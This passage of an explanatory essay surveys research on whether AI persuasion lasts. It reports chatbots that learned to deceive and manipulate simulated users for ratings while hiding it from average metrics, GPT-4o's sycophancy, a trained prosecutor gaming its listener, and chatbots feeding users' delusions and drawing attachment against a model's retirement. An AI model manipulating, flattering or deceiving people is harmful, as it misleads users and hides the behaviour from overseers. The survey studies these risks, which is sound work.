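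A simulated listener that exaggerates could still be useful for training, as long as the messages that work best on it also work best on people. Across the experiment's four persuasion strategies, several correlations between people's responses and AI listeners' responses were strongly negative, but four strategies are far too few to conclude anything.

The researchers chose those strategies by testing seven in 15,000 simulated conversations and keeping the best four. Scientific information was among the three they dropped. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, information was the most effective of eight strategies with real people. The topics and models were different, so this isn't a direct contradiction, but a developer who relied on simulated listeners might have thrown out the method that works best on people.

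Researchers sometimes check their simulations against human judgment. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained small models to persuade a fixed AI listener. They had 45 people read conversations and judge whether the listener's opinion shifted in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount, and the raters mostly judged that it did. This shows that the simulation looks plausible to observers, but not that the observers would have changed their own minds.

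Even inside a simulation, making a listener more receptive isn't the same as getting agreement. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a small Qwen model to persuade AI listeners with hidden reasons to resist, such as a dislike of pressure. After each turn, the researchers checked how strongly the listener model leaned toward "yes" on three questions. The questions asked whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether it now felt more open to the proposal. The reward for a turn was half the change in the average answer, so over a conversation the rewards added up to

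(final belief − initial belief) / 2

They compared this with rewarding the outcome, which combined the listener's final decision with a judge's score for the persuader's strategy.

| What the reward was based on | Full acceptance | Acceptance with a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief only | 19.2% | 37.5% |
| Outcome only | 35.8% | 20.8% |
| Both | 52.5% | 20.8% |

The model rewarded only for changing beliefs often made listeners more receptive, but it was not rewarded for getting a decision. When the researchers also rewarded the outcome but gave belief change twice its weight in the best version, the model moved listeners' beliefs about as far as the best version did but got full acceptance in only 30% of conversations. Similarly, changes in attitude did not reliably predict signatures in the petition experiments. Liu and colleagues say it remains an open question whether any of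 this transfers to people.

### Training on users' ratings

Developers could follow up with users of real products a month later, but they can collect a thumbs-up within seconds. That rating measures whether the user liked the reply. A system can earn it by changing the user's mind, but agreeing with what the user already believes is usually easier.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking help. The chatbots learned manipulative and deceptive ways to get good ratings. When only 2% of the users responded well to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify those users and behaved normally with the rest, so the problem would be easy to miss in average results. Filtering the training data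 with another model helped in some settings but produced subtler manipulation in others.

Those users were simulations, so the results could have been as exaggerated as the response to climate chatbots. But a milder version of the problem reached the public within six months, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 that made the model very sycophantic. It praised bad ideas and validated users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

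In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first explanation of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

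According to the same post, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The measurements that favored release had much the same weakness as the reward, since they too were mostly of immediate responses.

Ordinary updates can also affect how well a model persuades. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o, one from August 2024 and one from March 2025, a month before the sycophantic update. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. Both changes were larger than those the researchers got from their own reward model. OpenAI hasn't published how the two versions' training differed, so it's unclear whether user ratings contributed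 to these changes.

Anthropic also studied ratings, asking which conversations users like. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues used automated tools to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might be disempowering the user, which they defined as distorting the user's beliefs about the world, replacing the user's own value judgments, or leading the user to act against their own values. For example, Claude might confirm someone's theory that a relative is plotting against them, or write a message that the user sends word for word to their partner.

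Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with the potential to disempower them than to others. A developer who trained on those ratings without correction would reward the model for such replies. However, most people never rate a conversation, and those who do may differ from the rest. The comparison is also observational, and people who want an AI to take over their decisions might have rated any cooperative reply highly.

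### Hollow responses and harmful ones

A high immediate score can mislead a developer in two ways. The score can rise without the person changing, or the person can change in a way that is bad for them or for others.

Suppose the tram chatbot gets a hollow response from our resident by pressing her until she raises her rating to 60 so that she can leave. Now suppose it instead tells her, falsely, that the line will stop at her mother's hospital. She believes it, rates the tram at 60, signs the petition and argues with her neighbors about it for a year. The chatbot gets the same score in both cases, but only the false claim changes what she thinks and does.

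The courtroom experiment may contain both. One line the trained prosecutor used was "I urge you to update your belief", which refers directly to the number the juror has to report. It probably works on a language model because it reads like an instruction, and I doubt it would do much to a person. Invented evidence might, since false claims did work on people in the conspiracy experiments with GPT-4o. GPT-4o's flattery is also hard to classify, because a thumbs-up for it was a poor sign of quality, but some users did become attached to the model.

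The risk from an AI system trained on immediate rewards depends heavily on whether it really changes people. If people mostly respond without really changing, the system will be worse at influencing them than its scores indicate. But if it produces real, harmful changes, the scores may be about right, and the system is dangerous.

Asking people again later only partly separates the two. Anthropic's researchers also looked at conversations in which users seemed to have acted on what Claude told them. Users gave fewer positive ratings than usual when Claude had made a value judgment for them or steered their actions, and some said they regretted what they had done. But ratings stayed high when users had adopted a false belief and acted on it. In a follow-up survey a month later, our resident would likewise still rate the tram at 60, and the developer would count her as a lasting success unless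 someone checked whether the tram stops at the hospital.

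## Could a persuader optimize for lasting change directly?

The developer of the tram chatbot could ask residents about the tram again a month after the chat and reward the chatbot based on their answers. This would expose agreement that fades, though not false beliefs that last. To avoid the wait, the developer could try to predict next month's answers from what people say and do today. Or the chatbot could keep talking to people, so that no single chat needs to have a lasting effect.

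### Rewarding what people think later

A delayed reward is hard to use mainly because small differences are hard to detect. The number of people needed to tell which of two messages works better is proportional to 1/d², where d is the difference between their effects. If that difference shrinks in proportion to the average effect, so that a share r of it remains at follow-up, the developer needs 1/r² times as many people as with an immediate reward.

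Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on immediate responses from 56,283 conversations. The last column below scales up that number to give only a rough estimate of how many conversations would provide equally good training data from later answers.

| When people answer | Retention | Increase in sample | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the chat | 100% | 1 | 56,000 |
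| One month later, based on Hackenburg and colleagues' GPT-4o chats | about 40% | 6 times | 350,000 |
| Five to ten months later, based on the test against human experts | 14% | 51 times | 2.9 million |

At Barnes's rate of $20 an hour, a ten-minute chat and a five-minute follow-up together cost $5. The one-month version would cost about $1.8 million and the longer one about $14 million. Both are far less than the $100 million she imagined a developer spending.

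The real numbers would be higher. If only 69% of people came back, as in the test against human experts, the developer would need 4.2 million chats to get 2.9 million answers. People's views also drift for reasons unrelated to the chat. Suppose ratings from before the chat correlate at 0.9 with ratings right after it but at 0.8 with ratings a month later. The share of variation that the earlier ratings can't explain would then rise from 19% to 36%, nearly doubling the required sample.

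Waiting may be a bigger problem than money. Wei and colleagues trained their prosecutor for 100 steps, each using new responses to the latest version of the model. With a month's wait per step, that training would take more than eight years. A developer could instead collect delayed answers once, train a reward model on them, and use its predictions. But the chatbot would soon produce replies unlike those in the training data, so the developer would need to wait another month to check whether the predictions were still accurate.

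Companies that run websites and apps have the same problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, typically lasting between three days and three months. The companies care about results over a quarter or a year, but usually extrapolate from short experiments because longer ones would take too much time.

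### Predicting lasting change from early signs

Medical researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome they care about. In cancer trials, for example, the size of a tumor can stand in for survival. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when this is valid:

W ⊥ Y | S, X

Here W is the treatment, Y the long-term outcome, S the surrogate, and X what researchers knew about the person beforehand. The criterion holds if, once you know S and X, also knowing which treatment the person received doesn't help you predict Y.

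The rating at the end of the tram chat probably fails this test. A resident who says 60 to end an unpleasant conversation is likely to give a lower rating next month than one who says 60 because she has learned that the tram stops at the hospital. To predict their later ratings, the developer would need to know which chat each had, or find other early signs that tell them apart.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early signs into one prediction of the long-term outcome:

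surrogate index = E[Y | S, X]

Researchers can estimate this from a separate set of data that contains the early signs and the later outcome, then apply it to a new experiment that has only the early signs. Suppose that in past data, each extra point on the rating at the end of a chat goes with 0.2 extra points a month later, and being able to give a reason for one's view goes with 8 extra points:

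| | Pushy chat | Informative chat |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the rating | 12 points | 8 points |
| Effect on the share of people who can give a reason | 10 pp | 50 pp |
| Predicted effect after a month | 0.2 × 12 + 8 × 0.1 = 3.2 points | 0.2 × 8 + 8 × 0.5 = 5.6 points |

The pushy chat wins on the immediate rating, but the index favors the informative one.

The method assumes that treatment is assigned at random, at least after adjusting for X, that the early signs satisfy Prentice's criterion, and that they predict the later outcome in the same way in the old data as in the new experiment. Athey and colleagues point out that researchers can't test Prentice's criterion without data that contain both the treatment and the long-term outcome. Testing it therefore requires at least one long trial.

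They tested their method on a job-training program in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used data from three other sites to learn how early employment and earnings predict later employment. Six quarters of data were enough to estimate the program's effect on employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct measurement's. But six quarters is a sixth of nine years, and the early data included employment, the outcome they were predicting. The equivalent for the tram would be predicting support after ten months from about seven weeks of observation, which is much easier than predicting it from the last minute of a chat.

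### When the prediction has the wrong sign

An early sign can predict a later outcome well and still mislead about whether changing the sign would change the outcome. As with O'Keefe's smokers, residents who already like trams will rate them highly both today and next month, whether or not raising someone's rating today raises next month's. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that ignoring this kind of confounding leads to overestimates of long-term effects.

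In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate but makes the long-term outcome worse. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed some of the quality signals used to rank posts, such as those against clickbait. The affected users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. YouTube saw the opposite when it demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the comparison group's.

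Most experts at the workshop thought such reversals were rare. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same launch decision as two months. This supports the use of short experiments, but it is weaker evidence about persuasion. In the platforms' experiments, the new feature usually stays on, so the later measurement shows the effect of continued use rather than what remains after the influence ends. Two weeks of behavior is also a better early sign than one answer at the end of a chat.

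Optimizing for the index can also make it worse at predicting long-term outcomes. Suppose a platform finds that users who are active after 7 days are often still active after 60, and starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. More people will open the app on day 7, but that activity will no longer predict day 60 well. Sigerson and colleagues warn that an index generally works only for experiments similar to those it came from. A chatbot that learned to get every resident to recite a reason for supporting the tram could make the index in the table less reliable in the same way.

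Long trials that measure the same people twice can also make an early sign look like a better predictor of lasting change than it is, because the same chance differences between groups affect both measurements. Gilbert and Himmelsbach (2026) calculate how much this inflates estimates of the share of an initial effect that lasts in *Why Fadeout is (Probably) Worse Than We Think*.

For example, suppose 20% of each early effect truly lasts, true early effects vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and both measurements have a standard error of 1 point. If the errors in the two measurements correlate at 0.6, the estimated share is

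(0.2 × 1² + 0.6 × 1²) / (1² + 1²) = 40%

which is twice the true figure. Measuring the early and late effects in different people removes the shared luck, but noise in the early measurements then pulls the estimate down to 10%. Researchers can correct for this if they know how noisy their measurements are.

### Google's search ads

Google has used short-term measurements to optimize for lasting behavior. If search ads are bad, people gradually learn to ignore them, so showing more ads can raise revenue today but lower it later. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this learning.

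Google showed two groups different ads for several months, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what people had learned earlier. This is much like a follow-up survey after persuasion, except that Google recorded behavior automatically.

To track the learning as it happened, they also showed the new ads to a different random set of browsers each day. These browsers and the main treated group saw the same kind of ads that day, but only the main group had been seeing them for weeks. Across ten changes to the ad system, people's willingness to click approached a new level along roughly exponential curves.

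The team then built a model that predicted these long-term changes from short-term measurements. The most important factor was the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) measures this by how relevant the ad was and how good the page it linked to was. Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to user satisfaction and, over two years, roughly halved the number of ads on its mobile search page.

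A persuader could try to copy this method, and a company with long-term customers would have reason to. But each long study usually took about three months and added a single data point to the model, so even Google had what the team called "extremely small data". The model worked for changes to which ads people saw, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict. Persuasive messages can differ in far more ways than search ads do.

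Companies can also use such predictions to decide whom to influence. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) uses a surrogate index to choose which subscribers should get a discount in order to increase long-term retention and revenue.

### Could a good enough model of people replace the trials?

An AI system with a very good model of people might predict which messages produce lasting change without testing each one, but it would still have to learn what makes a change last.

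A system could learn from published research that information tends to outlast framing, for instance. But this research mostly reports average retention, and choosing between two informative chats about trams would take more detailed knowledge. More long experiments would help. According to Sigerson and colleagues, learning an index from experiments alone requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and many platforms have too few.

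A company with a popular AI assistant could also use years of conversations with the same users. It could look for people who discussed trams in January and mentioned them again in June. But people who ask for arguments in favor of trams probably differ from people who don't, which would confound any comparison between them. In a 21-month experiment with audio ads on the music service Pandora, several standard methods for estimating long-term effects from non-experimental data often gave biased answers, sometimes with the wrong sign.

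Chatbots provide a partial way around this. They usually choose their words partly at random, so two similar users who ask the same question can get different replies. With enough users, these random differences could work like many small experiments. But the effect of one reply is likely to be tiny, and few people will bring up the same topic again months later, when the company would need to know what they think.

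A better model of people could greatly reduce the number of trials a persuader needs. It's harder to see how it could eliminate them, because a system that searches for the best message will tend to find messages unlike any it has data on. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". Their evidence comes from current methods, though, and a system that understood people much better might need only a few trials.

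### Coming back before the effect wears off

Barnes argues in *Risks from AI persuasion* that a persuader doesn't need to change someone's mind permanently in one conversation, as long as the person trusts the persuader more than other sources and comes back before the effect wears off. She thinks human persuasion is limited mainly by how much personal time a persuader can give each listener, and that an AI system could have an influence more like an opinionated spouse's than a canvasser's.

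She describes two products that could do this. One is a companion that people become emotionally attached to over some months. The other is an assistant that people find so reliable in daily life that they let it filter their news and advise them on things they can't check. She gave each a 30% chance of becoming feasible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, compared with 15% for highly competent persuasion.

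A short calculation shows what renewal could achieve. Suppose each contact adds an effect e, and a share r of the total survives until the next contact. Right after contact n, the effect is

e + er + er² + … + erⁿ⁻¹ = e(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

Since r is less than 1, rⁿ shrinks toward zero and the effect approaches e/(1 − r). With one 10-point chat a month and 40% surviving each month, this is 10/0.6, or about 17 points:

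| Chat | Effect right after | Effect a month later |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 pp | 4.0 pp |
| Second | 14.0 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Third | 15.6 pp | 6.2 pp |
| After many chats | 16.7 pp | 6.7 pp |

By continuing the chats, a persuader that is good only at winning immediate agreement could therefore keep people at least 6.7 points from where they would otherwise be, without ever measuring how long the effect lasts. This isn't a durable change, because the influence hasn't ended. If the chats stop, 6.7 points of the change remain after one month and 2.7 after two.

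The result depends heavily on how effects fade. If 40% of the effect survives the first month and then halves every six months, as in the earlier example for AI's effects on policy views, the total approaches 47 points instead of 17. A company that tested only one contact could easily miss this build-up. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) finds that the surrogate index consistently underestimates the effect of continuing treatments because it counts only what carries over from the initial period.

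But the formula can't hold for very frequent contact. If each daily chat added 10 points and the effects faded at a constant rate, the total would exceed 300 points on a 100-point scale. At some point, additional chats must add less than the first.

### Do repeated messages add up?

In a study of 2,588 people, *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* compared one message about climate change with three, sent two days or a week apart. A week later, 32% of the effect remained after one message and 83% after three. However, three messages didn't persuade people more in total than one.

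This fits the formula badly. With weekly messages and r = 0.32, the effect right after the third message should be 42% larger than after the first (1 + 0.32 + 0.32² = 1.42), and it should then fade at the same rate. Instead, repetition made the change last longer without making it larger. If later contacts only restore the original effect, a monthly 10-point chat would bring people back to 10 points each time, never up to 17.

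The advantage of three messages had disappeared after eight weeks, when 6–8% of people were still persuaded. A developer who used a one-week survey as a reward would have concluded that repetition was worthwhile, but would have found no benefit from it with a two-month survey.

Baum and colleagues also tested whether repeated persuasion has a larger effect, using articles from partisan media about legalizing marijuana. People read articles in two surveys a week apart, and two partisan articles had no clearly larger effect than one. But the estimates were extremely imprecise, with the interval for two Fox News articles running from about −5 to almost 6 times the effect of one. Even if the second article were as effective as the first, a simple experiment on Fox News alone would need about 12,000 people to detect the difference between one article and two.

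Repetition can also backfire. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people who distrusted scientific authority found repeated climate messages exhausting and became less supportive of climate measures, while people who trusted it became more supportive.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report the closest test of Barnes's idea in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial assistant and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

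Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 that the single open conversation produced. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the covert effect.

The main reason is probably that the chatbot had few chances to persuade. Only 60% of the covert group had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. People averaged 3.0 such conversations if the chatbot argued for basic income and 1.8 if it argued against it. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

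Timing may have mattered too, since people gave their views right after the open conversation but often long after the last covert mention. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.10. That was still much smaller than the effect of the open conversation, and this group wasn't chosen at random.

The experiment shows that trust and regular use don't by themselves give a persuader many opportunities. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot that brings up its cause every day, or about users who come to it for political advice. A more insistent chatbot might also drive people away. Even with this restrained version, participants were more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations. Their trust and actual use didn't detectably change, though the researchers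 were paying them to use it.

### A month of conversations with a friendly AI

Barnes's companion depends on people wanting to come back. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested what makes people attached to an AI. They adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to create five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

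In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings from a single conversation, which developers often use for training, therefore overstated how much people would like these versions over time.

Attachment followed a different pattern. People who talked with the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that inclination a month later. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. A moderately warm version produced more attachment than the warmest one. A month of these conversations had no detectable benefit for people's emotional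 or social health.

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) also found that some signs of dependence increased with use, although different signs increased in different groups.

Some beliefs changed as well. After four weeks, participants with the relationship-seeking versions saw their AI as more of a friend and less of a tool, by about 14 points. Their belief that AI systems are conscious was about 5 points higher than in the other group. In the trial with a single conversation, the difference in that belief was about 1 point and could have been chance. This suggests that repeated contact can change a belief that one conversation doesn't. But participants in the four-week trial answered at the end of their month of conversations, while those in the other trial answered a month after their only one, so part of the gap between the trials could be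 due to fading.

Given these results, a developer who optimizes for immediate appeal has less need to plan for lasting influence. Optimizing for high ratings in the first conversation would favor a warm AI, and warmth makes people want to return. The AI could then become part of people's surroundings, like the accounts X users kept following.

Researchers don't yet know whether attached users are easier to persuade. Kirk and colleagues didn't have the AI push people toward a political position. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the chatbot beforehand and 0.021 among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. *Talk2AI* (2026), a data set in which each person had four weekly persuasive conversations with the same AI, may help show how influence develops over repeated contact. A direct test would have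 a warm and a cold AI argue for the same position every week, then end the conversations for a random half of the users and measure how quickly their views returned to where they started.

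## What have intensive efforts to win lasting allegiance achieved?

The persuasion experiments described so far lasted from a few minutes to a few months, while participants went on with their ordinary lives. Some persuaders have had far more control. In the Korean War, captors held prisoners for up to three years and decided what they ate, what they read and whom they could talk to. In the 1970s, a religious movement invited potential recruits to weekends where its members hardly left them alone. More recently, some people have exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot, although nobody seems to have planned the results.

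None of these cases was an experiment, and without a control group we can't calculate an effect or how much of it lasted, as we could for the tram. But the records show what people did, sometimes years later.

### American prisoners in Korea

China's army put captured Americans through months of compulsory lectures and group discussions. According to Global Dashboard, it started by encouraging minor acts of disloyalty, such as admitting that America had faults. A prisoner might then write and sign a list of those faults, and later present it in a discussion group or on the radio. Some chatbots collected petition signatures through a similar series of small commitments.

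The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed returning prisoners in 1953. His *Coercive Persuasion* describes the much-feared "brainwashing" as closer to intensive indoctrination. He thought few men had avoided collaborating altogether, and that most had at some point done things that seemed trivial to them but were useful to the Chinese.

Estimates of how many American prisoners collaborated in the Korean War depend on what counts as collaboration. The journalist Eugene Kinkead, who relied on Army sources, estimated almost one in three, but he included men who had only broadcast Christmas greetings to their families. The sociologist Albert Biderman argued in his book *March to Calumny* that officials had greatly exaggerated the problem. According to *Time*'s review, "Collaboration in Korea," he concluded that the prisoners behaved as well as prisoners generally have. A Defense Department committee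 reported in 1955 that the military had questioned the conduct of 565 returned prisoners and found grounds for serious charges against 192.

The website Korean War Educator lists 7,140 Americans captured, of whom 4,418 returned and 21 refused to go home. Nearly all the others, about 2,700, died in captivity.

| | Number | Share of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Did something for the captors, however trivial | most, according to Schein | over 50% |
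| Conduct questioned after return | 565 | 13% |
| Grounds for serious charges | 192 | 4% |
| Refused to go home | 21 | 0.5% |

Twenty-three Americans initially refused to go home, but two changed their minds within the 90 days they had to reconsider. *Former POWs say ‘Down with McCarthyism’*, a history published with a photograph of the men, reports that most of the other 21 also returned to the United States eventually. Some of the men had come to believe in communism, while some Black soldiers didn't want to go back to racial discrimination (*South Korean and American defector sing Internationale*). Others may have feared punishment for informing on fellow prisoners. The number who stayed is therefore a poor measure of how many were converted, because some may have stayed for other reasons and a convert could still have gone home to his family.

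Some beliefs changed more than loyalties did. Henry Segal, a psychiatrist who examined the men soon after their release, reported that many believed China's claim that the United States had used germ warfare. Some also said that communism wouldn't work in America but was good for Asia. The prisoners had heard only one side for years and had no way to check it. Segal examined them too early to learn whether the beliefs lasted once the men could read American newspapers again.

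Captured airmen confessed to dropping germ bombs and retracted their confessions after release. Biderman (1957), in *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions*, describes eight types of coercive methods, including isolation, and concludes that their purpose was to induce compliance. Wolff and Hinkle, in *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination*, describe prisoners elsewhere who had strong characters and every reason to resist, but who gave in to such methods and made confessions that were "palpably untrue".

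The retractions fit Kelman's account of compliance, in which people stop expressing an opinion once the influencer can no longer monitor them. But by then the airmen were under American authority and could be prosecuted for collaborating, so they had a strong reason to retract regardless of what they believed.

### Recruits to the Unification Church

Prisoners can't leave, so their compliance is weak evidence of what persuasion can achieve with people who are free to go. Recruitment to the Unification Church is a better test. Sun Myung Moon founded this religious movement in South Korea in 1954, and by the 1970s many people in the West believed it brainwashed young recruits, whom the press called "Moonies".

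The sociologist Eileen Barker spent years studying the movement in Britain. Barker (2011) recalls that she insisted on independent funding and a complete list of British members, so that she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted at least eight hours. She also gave questionnaires to members and control groups, and lived in the movement's centers for days or weeks at a time.

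Barker followed about 1,000 people who attended a two-day workshop in 1979. Accounts of her results differ slightly on how many joined:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Attended a two-day workshop | 1,000 |
| Joined for more than a week | 80–100 |
| Were full-time members two years later | about 40 |

Members showered guests with compliments and never left them alone, according to a review of Barker's book in The Spectator (1984). The reviewer concluded that these methods "work a bit, but not very well". At most one in ten guests joined for more than a week, and about half or more of those had left within two years.

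Critics of the Unification Church find 4% remarkable. At the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, only about 1% of the audience came forward to commit themselves to Christ, and they then went back to their families and jobs. The Church's full-time members gave up much more, after a process that began with one weekend.

These percentages don't measure how persuasive the workshop was, because guests had already chosen to come. Suppose recruiters had to speak to 50,000 people on the street to find 1,000 who would attend. The 40 lasting members would then be 4% of the guests but only 0.08% of the people approached. Suppose also that 30 of the 40 would otherwise have joined another religious community that year. The workshop would have changed which group those 30 joined, but only the other ten would have joined a religious community because of it. To measure the workshop's effect, the movement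 would have had to turn away a random half of the people who wanted to come and compare what became of the two halves.

Even with self-selection, the workshop could still harm people and help the movement. Its recruiters only had to find people who were open to joining and get them to a center, not convert a typical person. Some sociologists also argue that intense pressure matters more for keeping members than for gaining them, since leaving gets harder once a person's friends, home and work all belong to the group.

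### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. On August 7, it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. Within hours, users were protesting under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying users. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice, despite larger protests.

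In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% said the user depended on it for things like work, and 6% did both. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over losing what felt like "a friend of my heart".

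Not everyone was grieving. About half of the 31 posts that used words like "forced" or "imposed" made demands about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about losing a choice. Some of these people might have protested just as hard if OpenAI had removed a minor feature they liked.

The campaign lasted for months. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Those reasons included:

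- trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship (37%)
- the way the model talked and responded (31%)
- users' rights (29%)
- the lack of an equal replacement (28%).

A post could give two reasons. The percentages are rough because GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, classified the posts, and its classifications had been checked against human judgment on only 200 posts.

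Eight months of posts don't show that the attachment lasted eight months without the chatbot, because paying users could talk to GPT-4o for most of that time. Only the last six and a half weeks of Wu's data come from after the retirement. Posting stayed high for a while and then declined, but it hadn't stopped by the end. Wu also counted posts rather than following individuals, so we don't know how many of the August protesters were still protesting in March.

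The campaigners were also a small minority. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and OpenAI said in January 2026 that 0.1% of its users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. People who post about a model for months probably differ from other users in loneliness, free time or how they work. Kirk and colleagues' experiment supports the idea that a warm AI causes some attachment, but nobody has randomly assigned people to GPT-4o or a colder model and counted who campaigned for it.

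Still, people organized to stop a company from switching off an AI system, and their first attempt succeeded. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. The posts can't show what GPT-4o had said to these users beforehand, but being a companion people didn't want to lose would have been enough to prompt their opposition, even if the model had no plan to keep itself running.

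### Delusional beliefs in long conversations

Some users have come to believe much stranger things. A delusion is a belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to the users or their families. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved discussions of AI sentience. One user tried to found a church. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21% of their messages. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest.

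The consequences could last for months. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 185 reports of harm, about half of them from relatives, friends or partners. Clinicians found signs of delusions in 55% of the reports. In the 84 reports that gave a duration, symptoms had lasted a median of four months. A third of all the reports described a relationship breaking down, and 17% described someone losing a job. These figures can't show how common such harm is, because people chose whether to send reports to the Human Line Project, a support group for those affected. Some of the 19 chat logs came through the same group.

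Hospital records give a better idea of how often doctors see such cases. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care since December 2022. They classified 28, or about one in 7,700, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The true number may be higher, since the search could find only patients whose clinicians mentioned AI in the records.

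In 64% of the 28 cases, the chatbot made existing symptoms worse, and it rarely set off new ones. Of these patients, 61% were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. One researcher suggests that people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable because they are looking for an explanation of what is happening to them.

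The Vanderbilt researchers also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o made such cases more likely. About 57% of the study period came after its release, so we would expect about 16 of the cases then even if nothing had changed. Chatbot use also grew a great deal over those years.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a statistical model to the 19 users' logs to test whether the chatbot drives the delusion or only repeats what the user already believes. A model in which each side influenced the other predicted delusional messages much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. A delusional message from the user had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. A delusional message from the chatbot had a weaker effect on the user, which lasted somewhat longer but still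 fell by more than half with each further message the user sent. The chatbot's earlier messages affected its later ones for longer, so it tended to keep a delusion going.

If this is right, a single reply had little lasting effect, but the chatbot renewed its influence before the effect of the previous reply had worn off, much as Barnes suggested a persuader could. However, the order of messages can't establish the cause. A user who is becoming ill may steer the chatbot toward a delusion and then write more delusional messages for reasons unrelated to its replies. Mehta and colleagues point out that an experiment to settle this would be unethical.

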